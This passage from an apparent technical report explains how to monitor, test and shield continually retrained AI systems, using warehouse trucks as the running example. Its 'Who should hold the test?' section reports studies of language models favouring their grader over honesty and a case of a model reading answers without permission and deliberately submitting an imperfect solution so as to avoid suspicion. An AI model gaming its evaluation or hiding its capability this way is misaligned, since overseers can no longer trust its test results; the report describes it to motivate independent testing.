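Here δ is the permitted false-alarm probability, Δ is how far the error rate exceeds the alarm threshold, v is the variance of one labelled result, and λ is a setting between 0 and 1. For the trucks, Δ and v are both about 0.0001. With δ = 5% and λ = 0.5, which is close to the best choice, the delay is about 99,000 audited encounters, or 99 days. The auditors would have found about ten misses by then. The method needs so much evidence because its guarantee covers almost any pattern of errors.

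The formula assumes that the fault is present from the first day. If it appears after 300 good days, those days hold down the average miss rate. With an alarm threshold of ten misses per million, the average since deployment would take another 30 days to reach the threshold, even if the company knew about every miss. The company could restart the average regularly, but each decision would then be based on less data.

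The misses may also be concentrated in one group, such as everyone who wears a certain coat. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a method for finding such groups, but it needs data on those groups.

Slow drift can delay an alarm further. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) tested monitors that compare a simulated robot's sensor readings with its internal model's predictions. At nearly every drift strength tested, a one-legged hopping robot lost control before the monitor detected the drift. A fault that rose and fell in a regular wave produced signals that looked like normal operation. A truck's camera mount that shifts with the daily temperature cycle might also produce normal-looking signals.

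### Choosing an alarm threshold

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real faults. *KAISEN* (2026) tests three thresholds on clinical risk models with artificially introduced drift, in 48 runs. The strictest raised no false alarms in one patient group, but according to the study, a degraded model would keep scoring patients during the longer delay before detection. The average delay can also be misleadingly short because it excludes runs in which the monitor never detected the drift.

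Some tests allow occasional false alarms so that they can detect changes sooner. Prinster and colleagues tried one that raises a false alarm no more than once per 20,000 observations on average. It cut the detection delay on the medical spending data from 116 observations to 102. For the trucks, one false alarm per 20,000 audited encounters would mean one every 20 days. If the same test ran on all 100,000 daily encounters, it could raise five a day, and people would soon ignore them.

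Published figures also depend on how researchers count correct alarms. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) counts an alarm as correct only if it comes within a set period after the drift begins. A longer period turns some false alarms into correct but late ones. An assessor therefore needs the false-alarm rate, the share of missed faults and the delay, all measured on the same runs. In medical imaging, the Mayo Clinic has put 17 of its own algorithms into use, and Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) note in *State of the AI* that few published reports describe what monitoring is like in practice.

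### After an alarm

The first response should lower the risk immediately. The trucks could avoid the affected area, as Waymo's taxis did with freeways, or slow down, perhaps under the control of a runtime shield. These measures should be easy to reverse, since some alarms will be false.

The company then has to find out what changed. If one truck's measurements differ from the others', its sensors are the likely cause, and having them measure a fixed target at the charging station can confirm it. If every truck in one building is affected, the building has probably changed. Running the previous software version on the same recordings helps distinguish a bad update from outside changes. If only the new version does worse, the company can go back to the old one, but that won't solve the problem if both do worse.

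Automatic retraining is a poor default response to an alarm. *What Changed?* (2026) tests several monitors on artificial data in which the inputs change but their meaning does not. Monitors that follow the error rate still raised alarms, which would normally prompt retraining, although the rule the model was meant to learn was still correct. Retraining after a sensor fault could be worse, because the new model would learn from the faulty measurements.

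Adjusting the alarm threshold can hide a drop in performance without fixing it. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes a model for detecting attacks in industrial sensor data. The model was trained on data from 2015 and performed much worse on data from later years. Recalibrating it with 2017 data kept false positives under control in 2019, but it still failed to detect attacks reliably, so fewer alarms are not evidence that a system has recovered.

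### Locked models decay

*Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (Platte, Thomanek and colleagues, 2026) tests how well locked models perform over time in a former silver mine in Germany. The models use a smartphone's magnetic sensor to identify which stretch of tunnel a person is in. After 34 months, the researchers tested the unchanged models with a newer phone, carried by someone whose recordings were not used in training. Over 299 repeated trainings, 95% of the models reached a precision of at least 0.39. That is 16.5 times better than chance, but still poor for locating someone underground.

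Time was only one cause of the drop. The phone and the person had also changed, and some apparent errors were disagreements about where one stretch ended, because the researchers had to reconstruct the position markers. The original test had also been too optimistic. Randomly splitting the first recordings into training and test data gave a score 0.41 higher than testing on a new person from the same period. Some of the apparent decline may therefore reflect weak performance that was present from the start.

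Performance can also fall faster over time. *Privacy-Preserving Intent Fulfilment and Assurance for 6G RAN* (2026) built a detector from one week of data from each of four mobile networks and tested it on the following weeks. Recall fell gradually on three networks. On the fourth, the weekly loss in recall grew from 0.012 to 0.084 and then 0.115. Average recall on that network was 0.675 without retraining, compared with a projected 0.763 with weekly retraining.

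Even so, developers may rarely retrain. González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*, cite a finding that only 2% of AI medical devices approved in the US reported an update with new data. They attribute this partly to slow and expensive re-approval.

### Adapting models can learn the fault

Test-time adaptation goes to the other extreme. The model adjusts itself during use, from unlabelled data. One method, TENT, takes each new batch of images and changes the model so that its answers become more confident. It does this by reducing their entropy:

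H = −Σ p(k) log p(k)

Here p(k) is the probability the model assigns to answer k. Entropy is high when the probability is spread evenly across the answers and zero when one answer has all of it.

TENT, which adapts a model to reduce the entropy of its predictions, can help. When Schirmer and colleagues gradually added noise to images, TENT delayed the point at which the error became unacceptable but did not prevent it. However, a model can also reach zero entropy by giving the same answer every time with complete confidence. When Schirmer and colleagues made TENT adapt much too fast, the model put every image in the same class after a few steps, even though the noise was mild. On a truck, a model that failed this way could classify every image as an empty aisle.

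The monitor detected the collapse soon afterwards. The experiment shows that such a failure is possible, but not how often it happens at sensible settings. A total collapse is also fairly easy to notice. A model that misclassified crouching workers as pallets with steadily rising confidence would be harder to notice, because its uncertainty would fall as its mistakes increased.

Test-time adaptation would also speed up data poisoning. The patterned jackets from the earlier example could work within hours instead of weeks, and no one would review the data in between.

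Slower retraining gives people time to check the data, but catastrophic forgetting remains a risk. González and colleagues note that mixing in stored examples of old cases helps, if the developer is allowed to keep them.

The trucks' weekly retraining falls between these extremes but is too fast for the audit. Each version is in service for seven days, during which the auditors check about 7,000 encounters. If a version misses one person in 10,000, the auditors have about a 50% chance of finding none of its misses before the next version replaces it. By then it has missed about 70 people, and its recordings have become training data for its successor.

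## How much evidence does each new version need?

The warehouse trucks need about 3 million checked encounters with people, without a miss, to show at 95% confidence that a version meets its safety requirement. The fleet takes 30 days to have that many encounters, but it gets a new version every seven days. A developer can save time by carrying over evidence from the old version or by testing difficult situations more often. Each method depends on an assumption that an automatic update can invalidate.

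### The zero-failure bound

The rule for label audits also applies to whole versions. If a version misses a share p of the people it encounters, and each encounter is independent of the others, the chance of n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the bound at 95% confidence:

p ≤ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If the permitted rate is one miss in a million encounters, n must be about 3 million. One week provides 700,000 encounters, which support a bound of only 4.3 misses in a million, over four times the permitted rate.

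To pass reliably, a version also has to be much better than the requirement. If it misses exactly one person in a million, it has a 5% chance of getting through 3 million encounters without a miss. If it misses one in ten million, the chance is 74%. If it misses one person during the test, the company needs about 4.7 million encounters in total, or 47 days, to support the same claim.

Only encounters that auditors have checked count as evidence, and if they check 1% of all encounters, they would need more than eight years to check 3 million. The fleet's own labels can't replace these checks because they leave out the people the fleet missed.

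Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this argument to cars in 2016, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) repeats their calculation. Human drivers in the US had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013, so a driverless car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatal event to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no worse. Even the driverless miles of Waymo's whole fleet would not show this for any one version, because they are spread over many.

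### If encounters are not independent

Repeated encounters with the same worker in the same pose add little evidence, just as neighbouring video frames add little to a label audit. If encounters came in groups of ten that succeed or fail together, 3 million encounters would provide as much evidence as 300,000 independent ones, and the bound would rise to one in 100,000.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lets an assessor state how likely it is that one failure makes the next more or less likely. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) calculates how doubt about independence affects confidence. Its example is a monitor that decides whether a car should intervene and is claimed to make at most one wrong decision in 100. An assessor who is certain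 that the outcomes of these decisions are independent gains confidence with every correct one. If the assessor has any doubt, worst-case confidence rises at first but eventually falls towards zero as the run of correct decisions continues, because a very long run may only mean that the car has stayed in easy conditions.

Salako and Muhammad also show why the log should separate false alarms from misses. In one example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. Regaining the lost confidence takes roughly 10 billion further correct decisions if the analysis treats all errors alike, but about 10 trillion if it separates the two kinds. These numbers come from an illustrative target, but the thousandfold gap shows that a cautious calculation can be too optimistic when the log doesn't record the type of error.

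It is sometimes hard to tell which kind of error occurred. If a truck brakes and nobody gets hurt, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise to judge whether the braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad assume that these judgements are correct.

### When does the old version's record count?

Pooling the records of several versions would give the company only their average miss rate. Over 30 days the trucks run four or five versions, and 3 million clean encounters would show that the average is acceptable. But one version could have four times the permitted miss rate if the others were nearly perfect, and the average does not measure the next version's miss rate.

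The company could also treat the versions themselves as the sample. If it knew that 52 versions in a row had been safe, and the improvement loop had not changed, it could conclude with 95% confidence that the loop produces an unsafe version less than about 5.6% of the time. That is still a high risk for each update, and the company would need 30 days per version to know that it was safe.

Conservative Bayesian inference is a more careful way to carry evidence over. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a full description of how likely each possible miss rate seems before testing, and updates it with the test results. When failures are rare, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and few assessors could defend every detail of one. In the conservative method, the assessor states only a few beliefs that they can defend. The calculation then uses whichever prior consistent with those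 beliefs gives the least favourable answer.

For a single version, the assessor might be θ confident that the miss rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, which is stricter than the permitted rate p. In the worst case, the miss rate is exactly ε if the design met its goal and just above p if it did not. After n clean encounters, the confidence that the version is safe enough is:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

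According to Zhao and colleagues, an assessor who is 90% confident that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million fatality-free miles instead of 275 million, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

For an update, the formulas also include the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. If the old version has driven 69 million clean miles, the new one needs no further miles if the assessor is certain, about 19 million at 99% confidence, and about 170 million at 80%. The table applies the same formulas to the trucks, with a goal of one miss in 100 million.

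| What the assessor believes beforehand | Clean encounters needed | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (zero-failure bound) | 3.0 million | 30 |
| 10% confident that the version meets the goal | 5.2 million | 52 |
| 90% confident that the version meets the goal | 0.75 million | 7.5 |
| After 0.75 million clean encounters with the old version: | | |
| Certain that the new version is no worse | 0 | 0 |
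| 99% confident that it is no worse | 0.21 million | 2 |
| 80% confident that it is no worse | 1.9 million | 19 |

With 99% confidence, weekly updates would be feasible. At 80%, the new version needs more evidence than the old one did, because there is no longer direct confidence in its design, only a comparison with the old version. A longer record for the old version can even weaken the case for the new one. Under the least favourable prior, a spotless record eventually suggests that the old version was exceptionally good, so the new one could still be unsafe.

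Justifying the 99% is difficult. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing confidence on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, which would suit a truck with a fixed radar brake. An engineer who changes one timing parameter can also explain why the change should do no harm. Nobody can explain this for thousands of retrained weights, and a direct comparison takes too long. If a candidate halves a miss rate of one in a million, the company would need roughly 37 million encounters, or a year of testing at full speed, for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, assuming that the two versions' misses are unrelated.

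Small doubts also add up. If the assessor is 99% confident that each weekly update didn't make the agent worse, and the doubts are independent, the chance that none of 52 updates did is only 59%.

Old evidence loses value in a new environment too. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving. Difficult scenarios fall from 14% to 9%, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Even then, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. The method does not yet cover a change of software. If the trucks moved into a cold store, the assessor would not even have grounds to believe that the new conditions were at least as safe.

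### Four ways to test faster

A regression test runs every candidate on a fixed collection of earlier cases, including past failures. It takes minutes and is good at catching the return of a known fault, but a developer who relies on it must assume that new faults will resemble old ones. Such a test might not have caught Waymo's school-bus fault, for example, because that fault came from a new combination of features.

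Simulation can produce 3 million encounters overnight, but they count as evidence only if the simulated sensors and people behave like real ones. Suppose one real encounter in 100,000 involves a kind of lens fog that the simulator leaves out, and the truck misses half of the people it meets in that fog. The real miss rate is then at least five in a million, even if the truck never misses anyone in simulation.

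Importance sampling makes better use of each test by choosing dangerous situations more often than they occur in service. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article by a company that provides technical assurance, describes the procedure:

1. A statistical model learns from early tests where safe behaviour gives way to failure, and picks further tests near that boundary.
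2. The developer draws some tests from the dangerous region and the rest from normal operation, in case the model is wrong about where failures occur.
3. Each result gets a weight that corrects for the extra dangerous tests.
4. The weighted results give an estimate of the failure rate in normal operation and an upper bound on it.

If f(x) is how often situation x occurs in service and g(x) is how often the developer tests it, the estimate is:

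miss rate ≈ (1/n) Σ [f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)] × miss(xᵢ)

Here miss(xᵢ) is 1 if the truck misses the person in test i and 0 otherwise. Suppose one encounter in 2,000 involves a crouching worker, and the trucks miss one crouching worker in 1,000 and nobody else. The overall miss rate is then one in two million, so ordinary testing would produce a miss about every 20 days. If half of 20,000 tests involve crouching workers, they will produce about ten misses. Each miss has a weight of 1/1,000, so the estimate is 10 × 0.001 / 20,000, or one in two million, which matches the overall miss rate.

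DNV reports tighter bounds than ordinary random testing gives in simulations of adaptive cruise control and a small drone. But the method saves work only on dangers the developer has located. In the truck example, the remaining 10,000 tests cover all other situations. If they produce no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate in those situations is about 300 in a million, which is far too weak.

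The weights also have to be right. If stocktaking makes crouching five times as common, the true risk is five times the estimate. A retrained detector may also fail in new places, so the developer has to repeat the search for every version.

Incremental network verification uses mathematical proof instead of statistical evidence. A verifier might prove that no small change in brightness can make a detector miss a person in a given image. After an update, it reuses the parts of the old proof that still hold and checks only the rest. This works best when the weights have changed little. The developer also has to write the required behaviour as a mathematical condition on the inputs. That is possible for brightness, but nobody has a formula that picks out every image containing a person. The proof therefore covers only small variations of chosen images, not everything the detector could see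 in the warehouse.

### Why repeated testing favours lucky candidates

An acceptance test that rarely makes mistakes will still make some if the fleet uses it every week. Suppose a worthless candidate has a 5% chance of passing. Over a year of 52 worthless candidates, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

On average, two or three would pass, and each would look like progress.

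In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured this effect across 2,000 simulated improvement runs of 40 rounds each. The simulated system chose settings for a numerical calculation, so the researchers knew the true value of every change. When a candidate only had to beat the current version on eight sampled cases, the system accepted at least one change that brought no improvement in 76.5% of the runs. That figure includes changes that had no effect, so it overstates the harm.

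They control the problem with an error budget. The developer chooses a total risk δ, such as 5%, of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement, and gives each test a share of it. One possible schedule is:

αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)]

The shares add up to no more than δ, however many tests follow. If δ is 5%, the first candidate can have at most a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, the tenth 0.045% and the 52nd 0.0018%. Failed and interrupted tests also use up their share, so a developer can't simply try again.

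The guarantee holds only if the developer freezes the candidate before collecting fresh evidence about it. Later candidates also need more evidence. For a general-purpose test that Wu and colleagues analyse, about 200,000 paired cases are enough for an 80% chance of accepting a first candidate that is truly one percentage point better. For the 52nd candidate, the same chance requires about 420,000. An assessor should also ask how many real improvements the test accepts, because a system that rejects everything would never exceed its error budget.

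Reusing a held-out set causes a related problem. If 52 equally good versions each succeed on 90% of cases and their errors are unrelated, luck alone will put the best score on 1,000 held-out cases about two points above the true rate. If the developer picks that version and reports the same score, the two points look like an improvement. This can happen without training on the held-out cases, as with DriveDreamer-RSI's validation scenes.

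Wu and colleagues allow a developer to draw new random cases from a fixed pool once the candidate is frozen, even if some have appeared before. The result is valid for that pool, which for the trucks would be last year's recordings, but it does not show how the candidate will perform elsewhere.

### Better answers from worse evidence

A score can also rise for the wrong reason. *VISIONSI* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that answer questions about images and draw boxes around the parts they consider relevant. A method called GEPA revises the harness and keeps revisions that produce more correct answers, while the models' weights stay fixed.

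GEPA raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 percentage points across three models. When the researchers blurred the whole image, 3.8 of those points remained, so about half of the gain did not depend on seeing the image clearly.

One question was what a bus was made of. The original agent answered "metal" and drew a box around the bus that overlapped the correct box by 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. The improved agent also answered "metal" but drew its box around a bicycle. Its new instructions included "metal" as an example answer to questions about materials, and it kept giving that answer no matter how blurred the picture became.

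Jin and colleagues use the term "evidence drift" for cases where a revision is kept because it improves the agent's answers, even though the agent gets worse at locating the evidence for them. The term does not refer to drift in the surroundings. They do not measure how often this happens among accepted revisions. The boxes also show only what the agent reports as evidence, and the agent may rely on something else.

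Their remedy adds a second part to the score. The system blurs the whole image and measures how much the model's support for the correct answer falls. It then blurs only a region that the model has marked as relevant. If that causes much of the same fall, the region probably matters, and candidates get credit for drawing their boxes there. With this addition to GEPA, average accuracy over four models and five kinds of images rose from 58.7% to 67.0%, and the average overlap of the boxes rose from 36.4% to 47.2%. In a separate test on one model, removing the visual credit cut the overlap from 37.3% to 16.6% but lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points, so the change would have been easy to miss from accuracy alone.

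The trucks could develop the same fault. If most recorded people stand near loading doors, a candidate can raise its score by relying on this pattern, and then miss someone in the middle of an aisle. Running the acceptance test again on blurred images would be an easy way to find such gains.

### Losses that an average conceals

For one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the remedy raised average accuracy over the five kinds of images from 68.4% to 73.9% but lowered accuracy on driving questions from 61.0% to 52.9%. A developer who looked only at the average would have installed a version that was worse at driving questions.

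The trucks' requirement is an average over all encounters. If one encounter in 2,000 involves a crouching worker, a version could miss one crouching worker in 500 and still meet the limit of one miss in a million, as long as it saw everybody else. People who stack low shelves all day would bear nearly all the risk. To show that they are as safe as everyone else, the company would need 3 million clean encounters with crouching workers, which would take the fleet about 164 years. The company would therefore have to rely on staged tests with dummies.

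Tests on recent recordings can also miss catastrophic forgetting. Recordings made in winter won't show that a candidate has stopped recognising people in summer clothing, so the developer has to keep old cases and test each candidate on them.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes a "forgetting gate" that stores past tasks with the agent's best score on each, and shrinks or rejects an update if the average loss could be too large. With 100 stored tasks, a 5% error probability and 52 rounds, the allowance for chance is about 17 percentage points, even if the agent has forgotten nothing. Reducing it to one point would take about 28,000 tasks. Because the gate averages the losses, the agent could still forget one stored task completely.

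### A certificate for every edit

Sengupta's wider system combines such gates in an AI agent that repairs software. The base model never changes, but the agent can alter a small component that chooses between strategies and can edit its own harness. The system records the result of each decision and how much of the error budget that decision used.

To judge a harness edit, the system runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and calculates a lower bound on the gain. The bound is "anytime-valid": like the sequential tests used to monitor drift, it allows repeated checking. The edit goes in if:

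lower bound on gain − εW ≥ −tolerance

W measures how far the edit has shifted the distribution of scores, and ε is an assumed sensitivity to such shifts. The kth test receives this share of the total budget δ₀:

δₖ = δ₀ / [Z k ln²(k + 1)], with Z ≈ 3.39

The constant Z makes the shares add up to exactly the budget, δ₀, over an unlimited number of edits. Replacing Z with 2 would make them add up to about 1.69δ₀.

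If its assumptions hold, the certificate limits the chance of ever accepting an edit that worsens the agent's performance on the tested kind of task by more than the tolerance. It does not show that the agent is safe to begin with. Like the spectrum agent's one-point limit, the tolerance can let small losses add up over many edits. Wu and colleagues, whose rule requires a real improvement each time, note that earlier research on updated medical models called this problem "bio-creep".

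The assumptions are the weak point for a self-improving agent. The underlying theorems apply to data and tests that the learner does not influence, but this agent produces much of its own data. Sengupta acknowledges that the combined guarantee is a conjecture in that setting. The developer also has to supply ε, and no method can provide a guaranteed estimate of it during operation.

The experiments provide little evidence about how well the gate for harness edits works. Sengupta switched it off in the full-system runs because a round took about 90 minutes, compared with seven for all the other controllers together. In a run with the gate alone, it accepted no edits, so the agent was the same as the unimproved control. That agent solved 36 of 52 problems, the control 29, and the full system 34. Chance alone thus produced a difference of seven problems, more than the full system's reported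 gain of five.

### Who should hold the test?

Even if a developer does all this arithmetic correctly, the guarantee is lost if the agent can change the test. Wu and colleagues put four things in a protected layer that candidates cannot alter: the evaluator, access to the test data, the code that issues certificates and the record of the error budget. If someone changes the evaluator, the old certificates no longer support new changes, and the developer has to justify the new test separately.

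An assessor can let an agent rewrite its training code but not its test. This rules out full recursive self-improvement, which for Dong and colleagues includes improving the verifiers.

Keeping the agent away from the test's code may not be enough, because a trained model can learn to please whatever judges it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 language model saved during a training run without safety training. The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader, the program that scores its output, rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

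A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also sided with the grader more often as training went on. Højmark and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can strengthen this tendency, although the trend varied between evaluations.

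They also recount a case from Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Mythos model. The model gained access to the correct answers without permission, then handed in a deliberately imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

These were language models doing coding tasks, whereas a truck's detector has no beliefs about how it is graded. The risk is greater where a language model proposes the changes, as in the spectrum agent and the robot arm. Such a model could learn which changes pass the test without learning which ones make the trucks safer. The independent team that holds the reference data should therefore also run the acceptance test, report only a pass or a fail, and replace the test cases regularly. It should also check trucks at random during ordinary work, when a system is less likely to recognise that it is being tested.

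## What can be guaranteed while the system keeps changing?

A developer can let the learning part of a system change and still guarantee some limits on the system's behaviour if a separate, fixed component enforces them. The certificate then covers the fixed component, which stays the same when the learner is updated. This works well for a limit such as a truck's top speed, but less well for "never hit a person", because the fixed component has to detect people itself and will also make mistakes.

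### A fixed backup for a changing learner

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. Engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers and updating control software while a system runs, which is close to what a self-improving agent needs.

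On a warehouse truck, the learned software would choose the route and speed, and the safe controller would only brake. The monitor and the brake together form a runtime shield. The safety argument has four steps:

1. Engineers define a set of safe states, here all those from which the truck can still stop in time.
2. They prove that in every safe state, the backup has an action that leads to another safe state.
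3. The truck starts in a safe state.
4. The monitor passes on the learner's action only if it also keeps the truck in a safe state. Otherwise the backup acts.

The truck then never leaves the safe set, whatever the learner proposes. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem of this kind that assumes nothing about how the learned model works, so a developer could replace the model every week without repeating the proof.

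A fixed shield also eases the shortage of evidence. Each new version of the trucks' detector would need 30 days of clean encounters, but a shield that never changes needs them only once. However, the shield then has to meet the limit of one miss in a million by itself. Suppose instead that the learner misses one person in 1,000 and the shield misses one in 1,000 of those, so together they meet the limit. If an update makes the learner miss one person in 100, the combined rate rises to one in 100,000, even though the shield hasn't changed.

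### Stopping distance and the speed limit

If a truck travels at speed v, takes time t to react and brakes with deceleration a, then:

stopping distance = v·t + v² / (2a)

With a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 2 m/s², a truck needs 3.75 metres to stop from 3 m/s and 12 metres from 6 m/s. The shield has to keep the stopping distance shorter than the distance at which it is certain to detect an obstacle.

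Such certainty is possible for simple detectors. Bansal and colleagues use a conventional algorithm that groups lidar points into obstacles and involves no learning. Earlier work proved that it detects any obstacle of height y at distance x if:

y ≥ kx + b

Here k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. The further away an obstacle is, the taller it must be. The table shows what this would mean for the trucks if k were 0.1 and b were 0.2 metres, with speeds rounded down.

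| Person | Height | Certain detection within | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 1.7 m | 15 m | 6.8 m/s |
| Crouching | 0.7 m | 5 m | 3.5 m/s |
| Lying down | 0.3 m | 1 m | 1.2 m/s |

To protect somebody lying on the floor, every truck would have to drive slower than walking pace.

Even these speeds are guaranteed to be safe only if the sensors work and obstacles stand still or move away. If a person 5 metres ahead walks towards the truck at 1.5 m/s, the highest safe speed falls from 3.5 to 2.3 m/s. No speed in the table protects a worker who steps out from behind a pallet half a metre ahead. Bansal and colleagues regard crossing traffic as an open problem.

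The earlier design that Bansal and colleagues build on also stops too often, because it treats everything in its field of view as a danger and can respond only with a full stop. They reduce these stops by giving the shield the learned model's lane markings, so that it brakes only for obstacles in the vehicle's own lane. Safety standards normally forbid a safety layer from using learned information. Bansal and colleagues prove that using it does no harm here if only obstacle detection fails and if neither lane detection nor obstacle detection uses the other's output. In their test system, however, one network produces both, so one bad retraining could spoil both. A shield for a self-improving agent is therefore safer if it doesn't use learned information.

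The backup also limits how freely the learner can act, because the monitor must step in before the system leaves the region from which the backup can provably recover. A conservative proof makes that region small. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) enlarges the region for mobile robots by preparing several backup controllers and switching between them. The system stayed safe when faults were injected.

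### A shield that is unsure where it is

Many published tests avoid the sensing problem by giving the safety rules perfect information. In *Patronus* (2026), a simulated driving system receives the exact position of every road user within 60 metres, including a pedestrian hidden behind a parked truck. *Patronus* acknowledges that its scores are an upper bound on performance with real sensors.

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, design a shield that allows for errors in perception. Their example is an aircraft that follows the centreline of a taxiway by camera, with a small simulated robot in the aircraft's place. The method has five steps:

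1. Model. They divide the aircraft's position into five bands and its heading into three, which gives 15 states. The aircraft can go left, right or straight on, and the model includes the chance that wind pushes it off course.
2. Ideal shield. For each state and action, a program calculates the risk of leaving the taxiway or turning too far soon afterwards. It allows the action if the risk is at most λ.
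3. Calibration data. Of 5,500 images with known positions, they keep 15%, or 825, for calibration. In the simplest version of the method, each image gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true state.
4. Prediction set. For 99% coverage, the threshold is the 818th smallest of the 825 scores. Given a new image, the shield lists every state that scores no higher than the threshold. A clear image may leave one state and a blurred one several.
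5. Permitted actions. The shield allows an action only if the ideal shield would allow it in every listed state. If no action qualifies, the aircraft is stuck.

Conformal prediction produces a list of possible states and guarantees that the list contains the true state with at least the chosen probability, provided that the new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images.

A guarantee about one image does not by itself cover a whole trip. Scarbro and colleagues prove that an aircraft with perfect perception that never gets stuck will fail within n steps with probability at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. At their strictest setting, λ = 0.1, the bound for 30 steps is 96%, which rules out almost nothing. They leave the whole-trip guarantee for imperfect perception to future work. One difficulty is that they collected the calibration images from random positions, whereas a shielded aircraft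 visits some positions much more often than others.

### When 99% on average means zero in the dark

The coverage guarantee is also an average over all images. Suppose 1% of a truck's frames are dark. If the prediction set contains the true state in every bright frame and in none of the dark ones, coverage is:

0.99 × 100% + 0.01 × 0% = 99%

The guarantee holds even though the shield is wrong whenever the lights are off. If encounters follow the same pattern, the shield is wrong in 1,000 of them a day.

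A developer can calibrate dark frames separately, but each group then needs its own data. The method needs at least 99 calibration examples per group for 99% coverage and 999,999 for an error rate of one in a million. With fewer, the only valid prediction set contains every possible state. The developer also has to identify each group in advance, so only the average guarantee would apply to people in a new type of coat.

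### Keeping track over time

A single blurred image may leave an agent's location ambiguous even when the last ten images together make it clear. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) therefore builds a shield that keeps a running estimate of where the agent is.

They again assume an exact model of how the agent moves. From labelled data, they count how often the detector gives each output in each true state, and turn the counts into intervals that contain all the true probabilities with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. While the agent runs, the shield computes the range of beliefs that fit the agent's actions and observations so far. It allows an action only if the ideal shield would allow it with probability at least β, even under the least favourable belief in that range.

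Using the numbers from one of their examples, suppose the truck's shield puts the chance that an aisle is clear at 40% to 60%. The detector reports "clear" in 70% to 90% of clear aisles and 20% to 40% of blocked ones. After one "clear" report, the chance that the aisle is clear is between 54% and 87%. If β is 60%, the truck still has to wait. A second "clear" report raises the lower end to 67%, and the truck may go.

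This calculation treats errors in successive frames as independent given the true state. But a truck that misses a crouching worker in one frame tends to miss the same worker in the next, so it could become steadily more confident that a blocked aisle is clear.

Scarbro and Mangal also give a guarantee for the whole run. With the chosen confidence in the intervals, the probability of staying safe for H steps is at least:

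(βγ)ᴴ

Here γ is the lowest probability that an action approved by the ideal shield keeps the agent in the safe set. In the taxiing task, β is 95% and γ is 1, so the guaranteed probability of completing 20 steps without a failure is 36%. The measured share of runs without a failure was 66%. If a truck's encounter with a person also lasted 20 steps, limiting failures to one in a million encounters would require βγ to be at least 0.99999995.

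Each shield ran 200 times in simulation on every task. The table gives the settings with the fewest failures. The "single estimate" shield tracks one belief and ignores the uncertainty in the detector's error rates. The last two rows use the perception data from the 2025 taxiing study.

| Task | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Single estimate | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
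| Taxiing | Intervals | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Grid with obstacles | Single estimate | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Grid with obstacles | Intervals | 6% | 80% | 14% |
| Taxiing, 2025 data | Prediction sets | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Taxiing, 2025 data | Intervals | 32% | 46% | 22% |

The interval shield required too much computation to be practical on two larger tasks, which had 82 and 344 states, and a warehouse would have far more.

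### What has to be recalibrated after an update

The two methods respond differently to change.

| What changes | Prediction sets | Probability intervals |
|---|---|---|
| The detector that the shield reads | Recalibrate | Recalibrate |
| Where the agent goes | Recalibrate | Still valid, with a caveat |
| The surroundings or the sensors | New labelled data | New labelled data |

The middle row matters most for a self-improving agent. An update that only changes the trucks' routes also changes the mix of images, and that alone breaks the guarantee for prediction sets. The intervals still hold because each one bounds the detector's error rate in a single state. But a state such as "person ahead" includes both bright and dark aisles. If the new routes are darker, the error rate in that state rises, and the old interval may no longer contain it.

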